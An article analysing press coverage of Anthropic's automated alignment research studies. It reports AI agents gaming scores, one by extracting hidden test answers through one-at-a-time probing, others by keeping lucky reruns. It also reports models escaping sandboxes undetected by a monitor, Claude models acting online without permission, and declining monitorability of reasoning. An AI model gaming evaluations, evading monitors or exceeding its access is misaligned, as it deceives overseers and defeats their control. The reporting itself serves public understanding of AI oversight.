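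Having people read the logs isn't a simple remedy, because Arcadia's researchers found that people who looked through such logs often formed biased or incorrect impressions. A monitor from another developer, tested on planted examples, would be a better complement.

The monitor relies most on the agents' written reasoning, which usually shows what an agent intended. A re-run looks the same in the logs whether the agent is checking a result or hoping for a lucky one, and an inaccurate proposal may be careless or deceptive.

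The cases were found largely by reading the agents' reasoning, so they can't show how often an agent cheats without mentioning it. Researchers would need an independent way to detect that, such as comparing submitted models to find unchanged ones. This also limits the support for Anthropic's cautious optimism about the monitor.

Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors that can read the reasoning do better than monitors that see only the model's actions. They judged leading models to be generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

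### Newer models reveal less

Earlier research suggested that models had little ability to hide their intentions in this way. Chen, the August study's lead author, was also the first author of a 2026 paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*. OpenAI, presenting research on the same question, described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might change if agents learned to reshape or obscure it when they knew someone was watching.

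By December 2026 the picture was less favourable. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) had described in *Loss of Oversight* how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. Their employer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), then tracked the relevant properties when it tested new models before release. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of these properties were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

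Models can now do more without writing anything down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can work out that much silently could presumably also plan a simple cheat, such as resubmitting a model, without writing it down.

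Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes trials in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

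These results don't overturn the August count. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2 are newer than the Opus 4.8 agents in the study, and the study's monitor could read both the agents' reasoning and their actions. Anthropic had warned in its announcement that its optimism might not hold for future models. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Chen and colleagues suggest using automated researchers to develop better monitoring methods or to train the agents to be easier to monitor. Until something like that succeeds, a repeat of the August study with newer agents would be harder to interpret. If the monitor found cheating in only 1% of the records, the agents might have become more honest, or they might just have stopped writing about their cheating.

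## How much of the framing came from Anthropic?

Anthropic's August announcement had a section on cheating, which included the 2.4% figure that The New Stack put in its headline. Most of the other frames also closely match the company's wording. The outlets chose which frame to put first, often left out Anthropic's qualifications, and added some predictions of their own.

### Phrases in the announcement and the headlines

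A similar phrase doesn't prove that a journalist copied the announcement, since several of the figures are in the paper too. But the announcement was shorter and easier to read, and some of the matches are very close.

| Frame | Anthropic's wording | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| AI improving AI | "As AI begins to build itself" (announcement) | "a peek at self-improving AI" (TechCrunch) |
| Success | "For all 10 alignment failures, Claude found fixes" (announcement) | "fixed all 10 alignment failures" (The New Stack) |
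| Cheating | "cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%)" (announcement) | "tried to cheat 2.4% of the time" (The New Stack) |
| Beating human researchers | "outscored 28 human safety researchers" (announcement) | "beats 28 human safety researchers" (WikiTree, translated) |
| Low cost | "roughly $4 per hour" (paper only) | "$4 an hour" (WikiTree, translated) |
| AGI | None | None |

The New Stack turned Anthropic's noun, "fixes", into a verb. Saying that someone "fixed" a model implies that it no longer misbehaves. Anthropic wrote that the fixes "improved the target benchmarks", which can be true of a model that still misbehaves.

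Anthropic also focused its announcement on Claude. In the paper's abstract, Chen and colleagues write about automated alignment researchers without mentioning Claude. In the announcement, Claude searches, proposes, trains and outscores people. This is accurate, because the agents ran on Claude, and it is easier to follow. But the agents also depended on a shared forum, a separate evaluator and several monitors. Making Claude the subject of every sentence obscures most of that and makes a contest between Claude and 28 people an obvious headline.

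The outlets changed the emphasis more when they covered self-improvement. Anthropic's opening sentence is about the need for safety research to keep pace, and its six words about AI building itself are only background, but TechCrunch made them the headline. Still, Anthropic began with those words and wrote them in the present tense, although the June essay they link to describes full self-improvement as something that hasn't happened yet.

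The idea was already in the news. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* had covered Anthropic's call for AI labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. On 7 August, three weeks before the study, TIME published Booth (2026), *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, a long article about attempts by Anthropic, OpenAI and others to automate AI research. A technology reporter could easily have seen the August study as part of the same story, which Anthropic had helped to start but which also involved other companies.

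Some smaller details match as well. Webrazzi's summary describes Claude improving "more powerful models", although the study had only one. Anthropic had also used the plural when it introduced the trial as a test of whether a weaker Claude could reduce failures "in more powerful ones". WikiTree's article largely follows the order of the announcement, from the human comparison to the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, the agents' preference for known methods and finally the cheating. Its late mention of cheating may therefore reflect Anthropic's ordering more than Song's news judgment.

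Neither Anthropic nor the headline writers mentioned AGI. The outlets themselves added the boldest prediction in the coverage, that human AI researchers might soon have nothing left to do, perhaps partly influenced by a remark in the paper that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The prediction wasn't in the announcement, where Anthropic proposed that people refine the methods Claude finds.

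### What happened to the models' abilities

On 28 August, a reader could find three descriptions of the same result:

| Text | Effect on the trained models' abilities |
|---|---|
| Announcement | "without degrading capabilities" |
| Abstract of the PDF linked from the announcement | "while preserving general capability" |
| Summary of the web version | "while largely preserving general capability" |

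Even the web version was inconsistent, because Chen and colleagues left "largely" out of its conclusion. They reported in an appendix to that version that instruction-following got worse with all ten methods.

Anthropic's announcement did warn that the accepted methods might have damaged important abilities "that we didn't measure". The warning is sensible, but a reader would assume from it that the measured abilities were fine, when the clearest loss was in one of the three that the study did measure.

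The unqualified version probably also reached the most people. It ends Anthropic's short description of the work by Chen and colleagues, which search engines and social networks can show beside a link.

### The change of title

The announcement and the paper were both first published under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. By 2 September, five days later, a version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog had the new title by 11 November. Chen and colleagues do not explain the new title in the main text of the revised paper.

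The word "reliably" made the old title ambiguous. It could mean that the agents found some improvement on every problem they tried, which they did, or that the trained models had become reliably safe, which the Petri audits contradict. The new title avoids the second reading and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

That limit was already in the August abstract, whose last sentence was about "well-characterized failures". The revision moved the phrase to the title. "One-shot", which describes the human researchers' ideas, was in the introduction of the August PDF and is now in the abstract. "Largely" now appears in the conclusion as well as the summary. The main figures stayed the same, which suggests that the revision was meant to correct the emphasis, not the results.

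They also softened their August claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. That was too strong, since people had chosen the benchmarks, and on some of them a language model graded the answers.

One revision gives the agents slightly more credit. The August version described the usual sycophancy method as "following" a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, while the current version describes it as "building on" that paper's use of synthetic data. Anthropic's announcement said that 98% of the proposals used "one published technique", and Song repeated this. That description now looks a little too simple.

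The first reports came out before the paper had its more careful title. WikiTree published on 30 August, with the old title in its opening paragraph, and Four Signals listed The New Stack's article a day later. An outlet that had already run the story would have noticed the change only by comparing two versions of the paper.

### How often exaggeration starts in the press release

Anthropic's announcement served much the same purpose as a university press release, and good research exists on how those affect the news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

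| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures give a rough idea of how much exaggerated news begins with an exaggerated release. If exaggerated and sober releases lead, on average, to the same number of stories per release, then about 23% of all stories (0.40 × 0.58) would contain exaggerated advice and follow an exaggerated release, and about 10% (0.60 × 0.17) would contain it but follow a sober one. About 69% of the stories with exaggerated advice would therefore have followed an exaggerated release. The same calculation gives 69% for cause and effect and 83% for animal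 research.

This was an observational study, so it can't show that more careful releases would have made journalists more careful. Everyone may be prone to exaggerate some topics. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this with a randomised trial in *Claims of causality in health news*. They worked with nine press offices and changed the wording of some releases to match the strength of the evidence. When they compared releases by their final wording, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence after a well-matched release, against 32% otherwise. When they compared the groups as originally assigned, the figures were 56% and 52%. The second comparison is the fairer test of the intervention, but it includes releases that didn't end up with their assigned wording.

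In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner and colleagues added 534 releases from scientific journals to the earlier set. They found that news stories were also much more likely to include a caveat if the release had one, and that caveats didn't appear to reduce coverage of the research.

Both patterns appear in WikiTree's article. Song repeated both the overstatement about capabilities and Anthropic's warning that the human researchers couldn't refine their ideas. Sumner's method, which uses the paper as the standard, would have missed the overstatement because the abstract of the August PDF also contained it. The method would have caught "fixed", which was The New Stack's own word.

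### The April study

Anthropic's earlier study of automated researchers, published on 14 April, is a useful comparison. In both studies, Claude agents outperformed people and some agents gamed the score, but the April study also had a prominent failure.

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model (the teacher) stands in for human supervisors and a stronger model (the student) stands in for an AI that knows more than they do. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chat replies. The teacher labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the student had to learn the task without seeing the correct labels.

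The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that recovers 23% of that gap produces a student that is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 97% raises that to 79.4%.

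Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days. Unlike the 28 researchers in August, these two could see results and adjust their methods. But they had at most 14 person-days between them, while the agents worked 800 hours in total, or 100 eight-hour days. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

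The best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task it hadn't been developed for, and 47% on a programming task. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

Some agents found ways around the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

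In the cleverest hack, an agent extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing only one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. It did this for the five questions it was least sure about. The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

Anthropic wrote in the August announcement that it had "recently learned" of this trick and of picking the luckiest result, which is puzzling because both are in the April paper.

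Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, corrects the doubtful ones and retrains the student. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance. They suspected that they hadn't drawn out enough of what Sonnet 4 already knew for the corrections to work.

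Anthropic's April announcement said the test on a production model used the agents' "most effective method". According to the paper, the method was one of the best, but it had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task, compared with the record of 97%. In this case the announcement made the failure look worse than it was, since nobody had tried the top method on a production model.

### How outlets covered the April study

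Anthropic subtitled its April announcement "Using large language models to scale scalable oversight". Headline writers could take little from that subtitle, and the outlets chose their own angles.

The technology site The Decoder presented the success and the failure together in both its headline and its opening paragraph. The headline begins *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and adds that the results then "vanished in production". The article calls the gaming a "second red flag". It also includes the half-point gain and the extraction of test labels, neither of which is in Anthropic's announcement, so its writer had evidently consulted the paper or someone who had.

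Even so, The Decoder repeated Anthropic's mistake about which method had gone to production. "Vanished" is also a bit strong for a single attempt that didn't use the best method. But people who read only the headline would have learned the study's most important limitation, which none of the August headlines in the table conveyed.

The blog Intelligibberish led with the agents' attempts to game the evaluation. The summary of its article, *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), gives the result as "97% to 23%" and counts four methods the agents tried. The paper also lists four, but Anthropic described only two in the announcement.

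The April coverage suggests that a limitation is much more likely to reach a headline if the company states it plainly. Anthropic reported the production failure in the main part of its April announcement, saying "we had less success". The closest equivalent in August was the drop in instruction-following, which Anthropic left out of its announcement. An outlet that relied on the August announcement could report the cheating but could not have known about the drop.

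Anthropic was also less cautious about some of its conclusions in April. Wen and colleagues wrote that automated research on problems with a measurable outcome was "already practical". The August paper says only that automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term", even though it reports results on ten problems instead of one. Bolder conclusions in the paper therefore can't explain the bolder headlines about self-improvement in August.

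### The security incidents of the summer

Between the two studies, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July. The company had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, but a configuration error in another company's test environment gave the models internet access they weren't supposed to have.

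On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly acted online without permission during one of the institute's security tests. The safeguards were off in that test too, but AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic returned to the subject on 31 August, three days after it released the study, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

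There is little direct evidence that these incidents made journalists more interested in agents that cheat. None of the August headlines mentions them, and neither does Anthropic's announcement of the study. Song introduces the cheating with the extraction of test answers, which goes back to the April study. A link is plausible because the timing fits and because an agent that misleads a reviewer to get a better score is also pursuing a narrow task by improper means.

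In the August PDF, Chen and colleagues did refer to the incidents, though in a different context. They cited Anthropic's July report when discussing failures that seem too minor to test for in weak models but could become dangerous in stronger ones. The revised paper omits the citation, again without explanation.

The cheating frame also predates the incidents. The blog Intelligibberish used the word "cheat" on 23 April, more than three months before Anthropic reported the first of them. The word was the blog's own choice, as Anthropic's announcement at the time used "reward hacking". By August, Anthropic was using "cheating" in a heading.
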